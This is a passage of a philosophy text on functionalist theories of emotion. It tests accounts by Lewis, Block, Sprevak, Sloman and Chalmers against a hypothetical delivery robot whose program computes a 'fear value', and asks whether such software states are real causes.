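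Prinz (2004), in *Gut Reactions*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that emotions are perceptions of patterned changes in the body. Bodily changes are then part of anger's input as well as its output. Functionalism could still be true, since perceiving a change in one's body could itself be a state with a certain causal role. But to have emotions, a program would need a body, or something that worked like one, and would have to monitor its condition. The courier doesn't monitor a body, since it calculates anger from importance and blame alone.

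Even if bodily change belongs to the role, functionalists still have to decide how precisely to describe it. Evans (2000) argues in *Rethinking Emotion* that emotions are "substrate neutral", meaning that their functional definition doesn't require flesh and blood. He thinks many people find this harder to accept for emotions than for thought, because they see emotions as what separates us from machines.

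Evans relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between functionalism and the bet, made by many early cognitive scientists, that the brain's anatomy and chemistry don't matter. The bet did badly, but Dennett thinks this supports functionalism, because the chemicals that diffuse through the brain matter only for what they do. Evans concludes that an artificial mind with humanlike intelligence would need "virtual neuromodulators", his term for software that imitates these chemicals.

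The same reasoning can apply to the rest of the body. When someone is angry, a faster heartbeat sends more blood to the muscles. The courier's programmer could make the anger value cut power to the robot's lights and supply more to its motors. The modified courier would qualify if the role required only that anger make energy available for action, but it would fail if the role required a faster heartbeat, as would a Martian without a heart. As written, Level 5 is chauvinist because it names human bodily changes. A looser version could require the state to prepare whatever body the creature has for action.

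A looser definition doesn't guarantee that any machine can meet it. Evans says that nobody has proved that other materials can support minds like ours, and that the particular properties of neurons may matter more than functionalists expected. He treats this as an empirical question that thought experiments about robots and aliens can't settle.

### Martians and notebooks

Block's Martian example suggests that functionalists should describe mental states fairly coarsely. Mark Sprevak objects that a description coarse enough to include Martians also makes notebooks part of people's minds.

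Wheeler (2015), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, quotes Sprevak's statement of the Martian intuition, which is that a creature could have a mind even if it had green slime instead of neurons, and even if its psychology differed from ours in detail. Its pain might fade at a different rate, its reaction times might differ from ours, and even the large-scale relations between its memory and perception might be different.

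The misquoted philosopher failed Level 4 but passed Level 3. Another Martian might fail Level 3 too, because its anger is over in half a second or because its memory and emotions don't interact, so that anger leaves its memory unaffected. If that Martian can be angry, Level 3 is also too detailed. But a functionalist who retreats to Level 2 will struggle to exclude the extended courier.

A similar argument about belief applies to notebooks. Suppose a postman with severe memory loss writes "Number 14: dog bites" in a notebook. He reads the entry at the gate, feels afraid and skips the house. Suppose also that a Martian stores its memories as ink marks on sheets inside its head and reads them with an internal eye. If we grant that the Martian's marks are beliefs because they store information and guide its actions, it is hard to see why the postman's marks are not. His are outside his body,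 but functionalists classify a state by what it does, wherever it is. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made this sort of comparison famous as the parity principle, which says roughly that if we would call a process mental inside the head, we should also call it mental outside.

In outline, Sprevak's argument is:

1. Functionalists should allow that Martians with a very different detailed psychology can have beliefs.
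2. They can allow this only if they specify the role of belief coarsely.
3. Notes in a notebook can play a role specified that coarsely.
4. So, if functionalism is true, notes in a notebook can be beliefs.

The postman's fear depends on what he believes about the dog, so a sheet of paper would then be part of what sustains his fear. Clark and Chalmers welcome the idea that minds can extend beyond the head. Sprevak thinks functionalism extends them implausibly far, and he takes this as a reason to reject the theory.

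Robert Rupert disputes the first step. He is interested in natural kinds, the groupings that successful sciences use in their explanations. As Wheeler reports, Rupert's example is the generation effect, in which people remember paired words better if they make up their own connection between them. A notebook in which an experimenter has written the connections won't show this effect. If we define memory by such details, notebooks generally don't count as memory, though Rupert concedes that a notebook in which the learner wrote the connections might show the effect.

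Psychologists would presumably still say that an unusual person without the generation effect had a memory, which favours a coarser definition. Rupert replies that "memory" in this broad sense is a convenient label, like "Bell Labs research", which covers everything invented at one company's laboratories. For two things to belong to a single natural kind, scientists should be able to turn a model of one into a model of the other by adjusting and extending it, for instance by changing a parameter or adding a term. If they can't adapt a model of human memory to a Martian in this way, Rupert says that the Martian doesn't have memories in the scientific sense.

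One could turn EMA, the appraisal program that models human emotion, into something like the courier by deleting most of its parts. Unless this test limits how much one may delete, it could therefore place the courier's fear in the same kind as ours while excluding a sophisticated Martian's.

The demand for scientifically useful groupings also comes up in research on emotion. Loaiza (2021), in *Functionalism and the Emotions*, discusses the objection that functionalism can't provide a scientifically interesting taxonomy of emotions for experiments. He thinks functionalists can answer this objection and two others, and that all three partly depend on an oversimplified version of functionalism.

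A finely specified role can still allow a mind to extend beyond the head. Wheeler points out that people often reason with written symbols, as in mathematics. Bechtel, whose work with Mundale questions multiple realization, explains this kind of reasoning by the interaction between brain-like networks and symbols outside them. Bechtel seems to regard only the inner part as cognitive, but Wheeler argues that the whole system could count. His argument relies on detailed features of human reasoning, not on a coarse description.

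### A family of Martian states

Nicholas Shea questions whether the possibility of Martian minds requires us to specify roles coarsely. In *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, he distinguishes a functionalist account of what makes something a psychological state from an account of a particular type of state, such as belief. Only the general account has to cover Martians, so an account of human belief can include connections with consciousness or deliberate judgement that Martian states lack. Martians can have their own set of states, defined by their relations to each other.

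This gives functionalists a way to exclude the notebook. The postman's entry may not be connected to his other mental states in the right way to be a human belief. It isn't connected to any Martian's states, so it isn't a Martian belief either. The ink marks inside the Martian's head are connected to the Martian's other states, so they can be psychological states even if the postman's notes are not.

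On this view, the misquoted philosopher has a mind and the review has put her in some state, but that state may not be anger in the human sense. This is less chauvinist than denying her a mind, though it may still seem too restrictive, since her letter reads as if she is angry. We could use "anger" more broadly for any state that has a similar place in its own family of states, but we would then have to say how similar the places must be.

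Shea's distinction also changes what we should ask about software. An AGIMUD character's states are connected to each other, so the character could conceivably have its own family of psychological states, in which "fear" is neither human nor Martian fear. But the states of a central heating system are also connected, since its thermostat, pump and boiler affect one another. The general account would have to explain why the heating system has no psychological states before we could use it to decide whether the AGIMUD character has any.

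## Mad and Martian emotions: Lewis's test cases

David Lewis's Martian, unlike Block's Martians, differs from us only in what it is made of. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis also described a human whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects, and he argued that a theory of mind must allow for both cases. On his account, a creature's mental state depends partly on other members of its kind, so whether a program is afraid could depend on other copies of it.

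### The madman and the Martian

The madman's pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* quotes Lewis's description of its effects. The pain turns his mind to mathematics, and when it is intense he crosses his legs and snaps his fingers. He never groans, and he has no wish to get rid of it. But he is in the same physical state as other people in pain, which philosophers traditionally call C-fibre activation.

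The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but it consists in the inflation of cavities in the Martian's feet.

Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* why each case defeats a simple theory. The theory that pain is C-fibre activation accounts for the madman's pain but rules out the Martian's. If being in pain is instead being in a state that plays the pain role, the Martian is in pain but the madman isn't.

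Denying that the madman is in pain would not remove the difficulty, because less exotic cases also raise it. Lewis wants to allow that someone who is totally and incurably paralysed can still have a rich mental life. That person's pain has none of its usual effects on behaviour, but hardly anyone would deny that it is pain.

### Mad fear and mad anger

Suppose that whenever a man folds laundry, he enters the brain state that realizes fear in other people. It makes him hum and sort his socks by colour, and he feels no urge to end it. Suppose also that when a dog runs at a Martian, cavities in the Martian's elbows inflate, and this makes the Martian run away.

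The Martian's fear is as easy to accept as its pain, but the man's fear of nothing in particular is harder to accept than the madman's pain. We can imagine that exercise hurts the madman, but it is less clear whether the man with the socks feels fear or just excitement, especially if Adolphs and Andler are right that feelings alone don't distinguish emotions from other states. Fear is also usually fear *of* something, and he doesn't think the socks are dangerous.

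Mad anger is even harder to accept. If anger consists in certain judgements, as Vaidya argues, then a man who never thinks that anyone has wronged him isn't angry, regardless of his neural state. Someone who agrees with Prinz that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes could accept mad emotions more easily.

In some real cases, a mental state has lost part of its usual role. *Delusions and Madmen*, by Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, discusses Capgras delusion, in which a patient is convinced that an impostor has replaced, for example, their spouse. Some patients are hostile to the supposed impostor, but others live contentedly with the impostor and show no concern about what happened to the real spouse. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels think that even these patients believe what they say, because they assert it with apparent sincerity. This is evidence about belief, though, rather than emotion.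 The patients' assertions are also part of belief's normal role, so their state has kept much more of its usual role than the state of Lewis's madman has.

### Fear relative to a population

Lewis's solution has two steps, which for fear would be:

S is fear for population P ⟺ with few exceptions, whenever a member of P is in S, S has the causes and effects that fear's role specifies

x is afraid ⟺ x is in a state that is fear for the appropriate population

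Philosophers call this the mixed theory. The causal role determines which physical state is fear for a population, as in functionalism. Being in that state is then enough for an individual to be afraid, as in the theory that mental states are brain states.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares the madman to a defective calculator. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a mass-produced model, a particular hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one calculator, a factory defect prevents this state from doing what it does in the others. Someone who examined only that calculator would have no reason to interpret the state as a stored number. But Lewis thinks we would rightly say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state is in 58Cs generally.

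The theory needs a way to choose the population, since everyone belongs to many. Lewis gives four criteria for choosing a population P for an individual x:

1. P is the human population, since "fear" is our word.
2. x is a member of P.
3. x is not exceptional in P.
4. P is a natural kind, such as a species.

For an ordinary human, the human population meets all four criteria. For the madman, Lewis says that criteria 1, 2 and 4 favour humanity and outweigh criterion 3. For the Martian, criteria 2, 3 and 4 favour the Martians and outweigh criterion 1. Lewis would also count a mad Martian, whose elbow cavities inflate when it folds laundry, with the other Martians because of criteria 2 and 4.

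Suppose Level 1 is the correct specification of fear, so that fear is a state that is caused by a threat and causes avoidance. The ordinary courier program then qualifies as having fear. In one faulty copy, a corrupted file has reversed a sign in the motor commands, so when a loose dog raises the fear value to 0.40, the robot drives towards the dog.

| Case | Does the state play fear's role in this individual? | Population | Does it usually play the role there? | Verdict on Lewis's theory |
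|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Yes | Humans | Yes | Afraid |
| Mad human | No | Humans | Yes | Afraid |
| Martian | Yes | Martians | Yes | Afraid |
| Mad Martian | No | Martians | Yes | Afraid |
| Courier program | Yes | Couriers | Yes | Afraid |
| Faulty courier that approaches dogs | No | Couriers | Yes | Afraid, if couriers are the right population |
| Working program that only ever ran in one copy | Yes | That copy and copies that might have run | Yes | Afraid |

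If Level 3 is correct instead, none of these programs is afraid, because the fear value doesn't play that role in any courier. A state that doesn't play the role in an individual can be fear only if it typically plays the role in that individual's population.

The verdict on the faulty courier may seem odd, because an onlooker would probably call the robot aggressive. The comparison with the calculator also makes the verdict seem more natural than it is. The number a register holds depends on how people designed and use the calculator, and it isn't obvious that being afraid depends on anything similar.

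### Weighing the criteria

Alward objects that Lewis's criteria don't give the results he wants. Lewis says little about how to weigh them, so Alward supposes that they count about equally and that the population meeting the most criteria wins. He points out that humans are a natural kind whoever we are asking about, so they always meet criterion 4 as well as criterion 1. For the mad Martian, the result is a tie:

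| Candidate population | Criteria it meets |
|---|---|
| Humans | 1 and 4 |
| Martians | 2 and 4 |
| Mad Martians | 2 and 3 |

Giving criteria 1 and 3 less weight than the others would break the tie in favour of the Martians. But Alward gives two cases that require opposite rankings of criteria 1 and 3. In the first, humans belong to a larger genus, and in most of that genus C-fibre activation does what it does in the madman. The genus meets criteria 2, 3 and 4, while humanity meets 1, 2 and 4, so criterion 1 must outweigh criterion 3 if the madman is to be in pain. In the second, we must choose a population for an intelligent robot. Similar robots meet criteria 2 and 3, humans meet 1 and 4, and here criterion 3 must outweigh criterion 1. Alward concludes that Lewis's view may be beyond repair.

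The conflict disappears if belonging to the population is a requirement rather than one consideration among four. Humans are then no longer a candidate population for the robot, and criterion 1 can outweigh criterion 3 without causing trouble. However, this doesn't help with a mad Martian whose species belongs to a larger genus of the same sort. The genus would meet criteria 2, 3 and 4 and the species only 2 and 4, so the genus would be chosen whatever the weights. Lewis would need a further reason to prefer the species.

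Whether the faulty courier is afraid depends on criterion 4. If a product model isn't a natural kind, the population of all couriers meets only criterion 2, while the population of those with the same fault meets criteria 2 and 3. The robot then belongs with the faulty couriers and isn't afraid. Alward assumes that similarly designed robots are not a natural kind, but Lewis's calculator example suggests that Lewis would treat a mass-produced model much like a species.

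### Copies, versions and design families

Even if a product model can be a kind, someone has to decide which robots belong to it. Suppose 1,000 robots run version 1 of the courier program, in which a high fear value causes retreat. The company then sells 9,000 robots with version 2, in which a high value only makes the robot photograph the danger for the insurers. It also makes 90,000 other robots from the same basic design, which also retreat at high values. A robot running version 1 meets a dog and backs away.

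| Population | Robots | Share in which a high value causes retreat | Is the version 1 robot afraid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1,000 | 100% | Yes |
| All couriers | 10,000 | 10% | No |
| The whole design family | 100,000 | 91% | Yes, if 9% is "few exceptions" |

Biologists argue about where one species ends and another begins, but it is usually clear which species a person belongs to. There is no such obvious boundary between one program and another, since a company can change its software every week and a customer can change it again.

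Lewis can assign a population even to a program that only ever ran in one copy, because he counts some members of a kind that might have existed as well as the actual ones. In a footnote, he allows that people might turn out to differ so much in their "hardware" that someone's kind contains only that person and ways that person might have been.

This works well for a single copy that runs properly, but the only copy ever to run might be faulty and approach dogs. If the programmer typed the wrong sign, every copy of that code would have approached dogs too, so the value isn't fear in any copy. If a memory fault flipped the sign, most copies that might have run would have retreated, which suggests that the faulty one is afraid.

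But Elliott quotes a passage in which Lewis includes merely possible people in the human population only to the extent that this doesn't make the actual majority exceptional. Applied to the program, this restriction excludes the healthy copies, because the one actual copy is the entire actual majority and including them would make it exceptional. Elliott thinks functionalists have reason to drop the restriction, since it seems conceivable that the only person ever in pain is a madman.

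### Changing a feeling from a distance

If the relevant population is all couriers, the version 1 robot can stop being afraid because the company sells other robots, without any change in the robot itself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a human example. Suppose the state that plays the role of pain in most people plays the role of hunger in one man. On Lewis's theory he is in pain, but it seems he could become hungry instead by killing everyone in whom the state works normally.

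Elliott gives a partial reply by including in the population humans who have lived and will live, as well as many who might have lived, so murdering people doesn't remove them from it. Applied to the courier, this would keep deleted copies in its population. But it would also include future copies, so whether a robot is afraid today could depend on how many robots of another version the company sells next year.

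Lewis acknowledges the difficulty. He thinks the intuition that a mental state can occasionally fail to play its usual role, as in the calculator, conflicts with the intuition that whether someone is in pain shouldn't depend on what causes what in somebody else. He sees no acceptable way to respect both fully, so he compromises. On his view, the state is in the individual, but part of what makes it pain is what it does in others of the same kind. He says this dependence on others is limited because most cases can't be exceptional.

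Schwitzgebel thinks all the materialist options are bizarre. Each one rules out mad pain, rules out Martian pain, or makes what someone feels depend on other individuals. Giving up mad pain may do the least damage to functionalism, provided the theory can still allow for the paralysed person in some other way.

Smithies and colleagues argue that Lewis's compromise still excludes too much. They imagine a species of Martians who are all mad or, in the extreme case, a mad Martian who is the only one of its kind. These creatures share neither our physical states nor our causal roles, so Lewis can't say that they feel pain. Smithies and colleagues say we can still imagine these Martians feeling exactly as we do, and they call Lewis's theory chauvinistic for excluding them. They conclude that we understand words like "pain" partly from our own experience and not just from a theory of what pain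 does.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, denies that he has left feeling out. He agrees that pain is a feeling, and says that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing. So a theory of which states are pain is already a theory of which states feel painful. Pain's role, for him, also includes leading people to judge that they are in pain and helping them recognize it when it recurs. The lone mad Martian is therefore a counterexample only if we can know how its state feels independently of what that state does, in the Martian or in anyone else. Smithies and colleagues think that introspection lets us conceive of the feeling independently of what the state does, but a functionalist will reply that being able to imagine the Martian's pain doesn't show that it is possible.

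### What a role functionalist can say about the madman

Role functionalists don't identify pain with its realizer, so they can't say that the madman is in pain simply because he is in the same brain state as other people in pain.

Role functionalists can say that Lewis's madman isn't in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple functional theory on which someone is in pain at a given time if and only if they are in a state that is then playing the pain role. By that standard, neither the man folding laundry nor the faulty courier is afraid. The paralysed person is easier to include than the madman because their pain plays most of the role. It still comes from injury and causes distress and a wish for it to stop, even though it doesn't lead to movement.

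Alternatively, role functionalists can build the population into the property:

x is afraid ⟺ x has some state that typically plays fear's role in x's population

The postman, the Martian and the man with the socks would then all share this property. But this brings back the dependence on others and makes fear less useful for explaining behaviour, since knowing that the man is afraid, though of nothing in particular, would no longer give us a reason to expect him to run. The first option seems closer to the original idea of role functionalism, that a mental state depends on what it does in the creature that has it.

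### Fitting a role well enough

The paralysed person's pain plays most of pain's role, and probably no state plays any mental role perfectly. Lewis thinks a name such as "fear" can refer to a state that plays the associated role well enough. If no state comes close, the name refers to nothing, but the line between close enough and not close enough is vague. For example, he thinks there is no fact about whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from an abandoned theory of burning, referred to oxygen or to nothing. He considers common-sense psychology a much better theory, so he expects there to be states that fit its terms well enough.

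In the same article, Lewis softened his earlier view that a name refers to nothing if two states fit its role equally well. He came to think it might be better to call the name ambiguous, in which case "the courier's fear" could refer to either the fear value or the estimated likelihood of loss.

How near is near enough is a question of tolerance, not of grain. Suppose a specification of fear has ten clauses:

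1. A threat causes the state.
2. The state causes avoidance.
3. It grows with the importance of what is at stake.
4. It grows with the estimated likelihood of loss.
5. It affects at least one other emotion.
6. It interrupts what the system is doing.
7. It outlasts its cause.
8. It draws attention away from other things.
9. It affects memory.
10. The system can regulate it.

The extended courier, whose fear value also raises a second variable for worry, meets the first six clauses and none of the last four. Grief plausibly meets the last six, and for simplicity we can assume it meets no others.

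| Clauses listed | Clauses required | Does the courier's state count as fear? | Does grief count as fear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | All ten | No | No |
| 1 to 10 | Any eight | No | No |
| 1 to 10 | Any six | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 6 | All six | Yes | No |

The first three rows use the same list and differ only in tolerance. The last row requires every clause, as the first does, but its list is shorter. Lowering the tolerance threshold and shortening the list both admit the courier, but they differ greatly in what else they admit. Ten clauses allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of met and unmet. Requiring at least six of the ten admits 386 of these, while requiring all of the first six admits only 16.

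Counting clauses is too crude, because it could classify grief as fear. Some clauses, such as the one about threats, must matter more than others. One could write the tolerance into the specification, as "at least six of the following, including the first", and then ask only whether a system satisfies it, but someone would still have to decide which clauses to list and how many to require.

Allowing an imperfect fit with the pain role doesn't explain why Lewis's madman is in pain, because his state isn't close to fitting it. On Lewis's theory, the state is pain because of what it does in other people. Even so, Lewis thinks that if mental states regularly violated the principles of common-sense psychology, they would eventually lose their claim to their names, though the exact point is indefinite.

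### How many exceptions are few?

Elliott points out that Lewis's phrase "with few exceptions" mixes two kinds of leniency. For 1,000 couriers and ten clauses, it could mean that:

- 990 couriers meet all ten clauses, and the others may meet none.
- All 1,000 couriers meet at least nine clauses.
- 990 couriers meet at least nine clauses, and the others may meet none.

Elliott favours the third reading. The first requires nearly everyone to be perfectly typical, and the second leaves no room for a madman.

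He also thinks the definition should work in both directions: frightened people usually show signs of fear, and people who show signs of fear are usually frightened. Neither claim implies the other. A stoic might hide nearly all his fears but be afraid on the rare occasions when he runs, while an actor might show every fear she has and fake many more.

His main objection is that tolerating exceptions makes it unclear who is in which state. He imagines six mice with five neurons each, of type *a* or type *b*. Mice 1 to 3 have mostly *a* neurons and behave one way, and mice 4 to 6 have mostly *b* neurons and behave another way. The natural grouping is 1, 2 and 3 against 4, 5 and 6. But if each group may contain one exception, 1, 2 and 6 against 3, 4 and 5 works too. Mouse 3 is typical of its group in the first division but is the exception in its group in the second. Lewis's theory gives no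 basis for choosing between the two divisions, and a similar regrouping is possible for every mouse.

Large populations make such regroupings easier, since one more exception hardly matters. Take 10,000 working couriers and compare two states:

- **State A:** having a fear value above 0.30.
- **State B:** having a fear value above 0.30, except in robot 17, where it is having a value of 0.30 or below.

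Both states play fear's role with few exceptions. When robot 17 meets a dog and its value rises to 0.40, it is in State A but not in State B, so there is no fact about whether it is afraid. The same argument applies to every other robot, and Elliott argues that it also applies to every person and mental state.

One solution is to choose the state with the fewest exceptions, which selects State A for the working robots but also rules out mad fear. In a population with one faulty robot, a state defined to treat that robot differently would fit better than State A, so the faulty robot would never count as afraid while approaching a dog.

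Elliott also considers preferring the more natural state. State A is clearly more natural than State B, and software that runs from the same code will often have an obvious natural candidate. Brains are less uniform. After an injury, a region that normally handles one sense can take over another, so there may be no single natural brain state for each mental state. It is also hard to say what makes one state more natural than another without relying on what seems natural to us.

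Elliott doesn't think any of this refutes Lewis's type of functionalism, which he considers one of the best approaches available. He mentions another option, that a state might need to have the *function* of playing the role rather than usually playing it. This resembles Lycan's requirement of a purpose. On this option, the faulty courier's value would count as fear at Level 1, even if only one copy ever ran, because the programmer put it there to make the robot retreat. A mad creature's states would not count as emotions if they had no purpose.

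### A defence of the mixed theory

The mixed theory has had few supporters. Michael Raven defends it in "Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?" (*Theoria*, 2013). In the summary reprinted in Improbable Research's *Raven* (2014), he says that philosophers have widely derided the theory, and he offers a new version that he considers immune to the best-known objections. He also argues that the theory has a unique advantage in explaining why there is sometimes no fact about whether something is in pain.

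Lewis had already accepted some indeterminacy of this kind. He says that when equally appropriate populations yield conflicting results, the individual's mental states are indeterminate to that extent. We could then ascribe only the states that the individual has relative to every such population or, more daringly, any state that it has relative to at least one. The faulty courier is afraid relative to the population of all couriers but not relative to the population of faulty ones, so we would ascribe fear to it only under the more daring policy.

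Whether this is an advantage depends on whether such cases really lack an answer. That is easy enough to believe about a delivery robot with a reversed sign, but much harder about a person wondering whether something hurts.

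## Whether the states of running software are real causes

Every verdict on the courier program so far depends on the assumption that a number in its memory can make a robot retreat. Even Level 1 requires an internal state that causes avoidance, so if software states don't cause anything, the courier fails at every level. Some philosophers doubt that software states are causes, arguing that the physical chip does all the causing, or that which program a piece of matter is running depends on how someone chooses to describe it.

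### Program, virtual machine and hardware

People use the word "program" for several things. The program text is a list of instructions. It stays the same whether the robot is in a cupboard or facing a dog, and it contains a rule for calculating fear but not the value 0.40. The hardware consists of the chip, the battery and the wheels, which an engineer can describe in terms of charges and voltages. A running program also has values that rise and fall, and processes that start, wait and interrupt each other. This running system is a virtual machine, and the 0.40 belongs to it. (Companies also use "virtual machine" more narrowly, for software that imitates a whole computer.)

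Scheutz (1998), in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, complains that both sides of the debate ignore the difference between a program that could run on a system and one that is running on it. A robot with the courier program installed but switched off has no fear value at all.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, and the philosopher Ron Chrisley think that minds are virtual machines in this sense. They set out this view, which they call virtual machine functionalism, in 2003. *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016) applies it to qualia, the felt qualities of experience. They propose that qualia are properties of whatever virtual machine states lead people to think and talk about qualia. These properties may seem private and indescribable to the person who has them without being so. The word "qualia" would still refer to them,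 just as "gold" referred to gold when people had mistaken theories about it. The proposal requires virtual machine states to be causes, since otherwise they couldn't lead anyone to talk about qualia.

### One state at a time or many

Sloman and Chrisley contrast their view with atomic state functionalism, on which a system is in exactly one total state at any time and each input moves it to another. The states are "atomic" because they have no parts. Block's Coke machine works like this, and so does his imagined head full of little men, where a card on the wall shows the current state. Suppose two women are afraid of a dog, and only one has a tune in her head. They are in different total states, and nothing in an atomic description picks out the fear they share.

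Virtual machine functionalism instead describes a network of states and processes that coexist and affect each other. Suppose the extended courier stores five variables, for importance, likelihood of loss, fear, worry and battery charge, each with 101 possible values. An atomic description needs a separate label for each of the 101⁵ (about 10.5 billion) combinations, while a network description needs five components and a few rules for how each depends on the others.

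The processes in a network can also run on different time-scales. The robot might correct its wheel speed a hundred times a second, update its fear once a second, and revise its map of the town over several weeks. Some processes may have no connection with current inputs or outputs. While the robot is parked overnight, for example, the program could compare old routes and never use the results. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman (2010) makes a similar point about people, who can learn to think about numbers without necessarily behaving any differently.

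Some of these processes are also hidden from other processes in the same system. Chrisley and Sloman point out that a system may use sensory details to control a movement and then overwrite those details before any other process can examine them. Similarly, everyone who understands a spoken sentence processes its sounds, word parts and grammar, but only expert linguists are aware of all these levels.

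This affects how to write a specification of fear. Level 3 requires fear to last while attention shifts and memory changes, which is easy to express if fear, attention and memory are separate components. An atomic description has no such components, only a sequence of very large states.

### Deadlocks and fear values

Sloman suggests defining mental states by what can happen when a particular design is working, and compares them to deadlocks in computer operating systems. In a deadlock, two processes each hold something the other needs and wait for the other to release it.

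Suppose the courier robot's mapping process controls the camera and is waiting for the memory card, while its logging process controls the memory card and is waiting for the camera. The robot has stopped, although its chip is working and its program hasn't changed since yesterday, when it ran normally. A technician who asks why it stopped needs to know about the deadlock. She can then fix it by making one process release what it holds, which would also work if the robot had a different chip.

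We can check whether the fear value is a cause by changing it. On James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, one thing causes another roughly if changing the first, while holding other relevant things fixed, would change the second. Suppose a dog is loose and the program has calculated a fear of 0.40. If an engineer overwrites this value with 0.10 before the program compares it with the threshold of 0.30, and does so again after each recalculation, the robot doesn't retreat.

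| What the engineer does | Likelihood of loss | Fear | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.40 | Retreats |
| Sets fear to 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | Continues |
| Sets fear to 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Retreats |
| Sets fear to 0.40 with no dog about | 0 | 0.40 | Retreats |

The second row shows that the dog and the estimated likelihood of loss are not enough to produce a retreat without a high fear value. The last row shows that a high fear value is enough without them.

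The fear variable would fail this test if the programmer had used it only for a display and made the robot follow the rule "retreat if the likelihood of loss exceeds 0.375". Setting fear to 0.10 would then change only the display. In AGIMUD, where the code implements less than the design specifies, the same test would show which of its intended effects fear actually has.

### If the hardware does all the work

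One objection is that the engineer could lower the fear value only by changing some charges in the chip, so perhaps the charges were the cause all along. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the best-known argument of this kind, usually called the causal exclusion argument, against the view that mental states are distinct from physical ones but still have physical effects. Applied to the courier, it goes:

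1. The charges in the chip are enough to make the wheels reverse.
2. The fear value is not identical to those charges, since a different chip could store it differently.
3. If an event has one sufficient cause, it doesn't also have a second, distinct one, except in unusual cases such as two marksmen hitting the same target at once.
4. So the fear value doesn't make the wheels reverse.

The third premise is plausible for marksmen because each could have fired without the other. The fear value and the charges aren't independent in this way. In *What am I?*, Pollock (2007) compares a virtual object, such as a file, to a statue, and what underlies the object to the statue's lump of clay. If the statue falls and dents the floor, it would be odd to say that only the clay did the damage. Pollock adds that nobody should think a computer file is made of "epiphenomenal ectoplasm", a ghostly stuff with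 no effects.

The value can also explain something that a list of charges leaves obscure. Suppose the chip stores fear in hundredths, as a binary number in eight memory cells:

| Change in fear | Change in the memory cells | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 to 0.40 | 00101001 to 00101000 | Keeps retreating |
| 0.31 to 0.30 | 00011111 to 00011110 | Stops retreating |

In both cases the last cell loses its charge and the other seven stay the same. The robot stops only in the second case, because the number falls to the threshold only in that case. An engineer with a complete description of the circuits could work this out without using the word "fear". But she would have to sort the patterns into those that make the robot retreat and those that don't, and the patterns in the first group are exactly the ones that stand for numbers above 30. Another chip might use a missing charge for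 1, which would reverse all the patterns, but the robot would still retreat at the same values.

In *Virtual Machines*, Scheutz (2014) treats the relation between mind and body as a case of the relation between a virtual machine and whatever implements it. He aims to show how one machine can implement another even if the terms that describe the second can't be reduced to those that describe the first. "Deadlock" is plausibly such a term, since a list of voltages contains no terms for processes or waiting.

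The exclusion argument applies to the chip's charges as well as to its software. Someone who accepts the argument can reply that sorting patterns into groups is convenient for engineers but adds no new cause. But a charge is also a group, since it consists of vast numbers of electrons, and many different arrangements of electrons would count as the same charge. If higher-level states never cause anything, then hearts don't pump blood, charges don't turn wheels, and only the most basic physical states have effects. One can accept this conclusion, but it is not an objection to software in particular.

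Role functionalists face a further difficulty because they identify fear with the property of having *some* state that plays fear's role, whereas the engineer changed the state itself. The explanation "the robot retreated because it was afraid" has some content, because the robot could have backed away to recharge its battery instead. But it may still seem as empty as "the pill made him sleep because it had the power to make people sleep", since causing avoidance is part of fear's role. If the role is specified in detail, we can infer much more from the explanation, for instance that the state will persist after the dog has gone and affect what the robot attends to. It is still open to dispute whether this makes the property itself a cause or only useful to mention. A role functionalist could settle for saying that fear explains the retreat, while the state that realizes fear causes it.

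### Rocks and walls

Another objection is that software states are too easy to find. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall had the same structure as the program. Hilary Putnam, who helped found functionalism, had argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them, such as Block's Coke machine without its coins and cans.

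Both arguments target what philosophers call the simple mapping account. As *Computation in Context* (2024) explains it, a physical system implements a computation if we can pair the system's states with the computation's states so that the physical transitions match the formal ones. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's method for finding such a pairing, which we can try on a rock beside the courier. Suppose that the courier's fear values over seven seconds are:

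0.00, 0.00, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.08, 0.08

The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, if only because the radiation reaching it keeps changing. We can call its states during the seven seconds r₁ to r₇. We then define "fear of 0.40" for the rock as being in r₃, r₄ or r₅, and the other two values in the same way. Under these definitions, the rock went through the same sequence of "fear values" as the robot.

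The rock doesn't flee, so it still fails Level 1, which requires an output. Putnam accepted that inputs and outputs limit what an object can realize. But he argued that an object with the right inputs and outputs would realize every automaton that has those inputs and outputs. If so, the version of the courier that follows a bare rule would have a fear value just as the original does, and functionalism would be no different from behaviourism.

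Chalmers replies that whether a system implements a computation depends on what it would do in other circumstances as well as on what it does. If a lorry had shaken the rock in the fourth second, the rock would have entered some other state that has no label. The labels also don't cover fear values that never came up, such as 0.72. The rock matches only one run of the program and lacks the structure that lets the robot produce every run.

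Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock that reliably goes through a series of states and a dial that stays wherever one sets it. We can match the clock states with the dial at 1 to the automaton's states in the actual run, and the clock states with the dial at other settings to the automaton's states that didn't come up. Any such object therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind because, like a wind-up toy, they can only go through fixed sequences of states.

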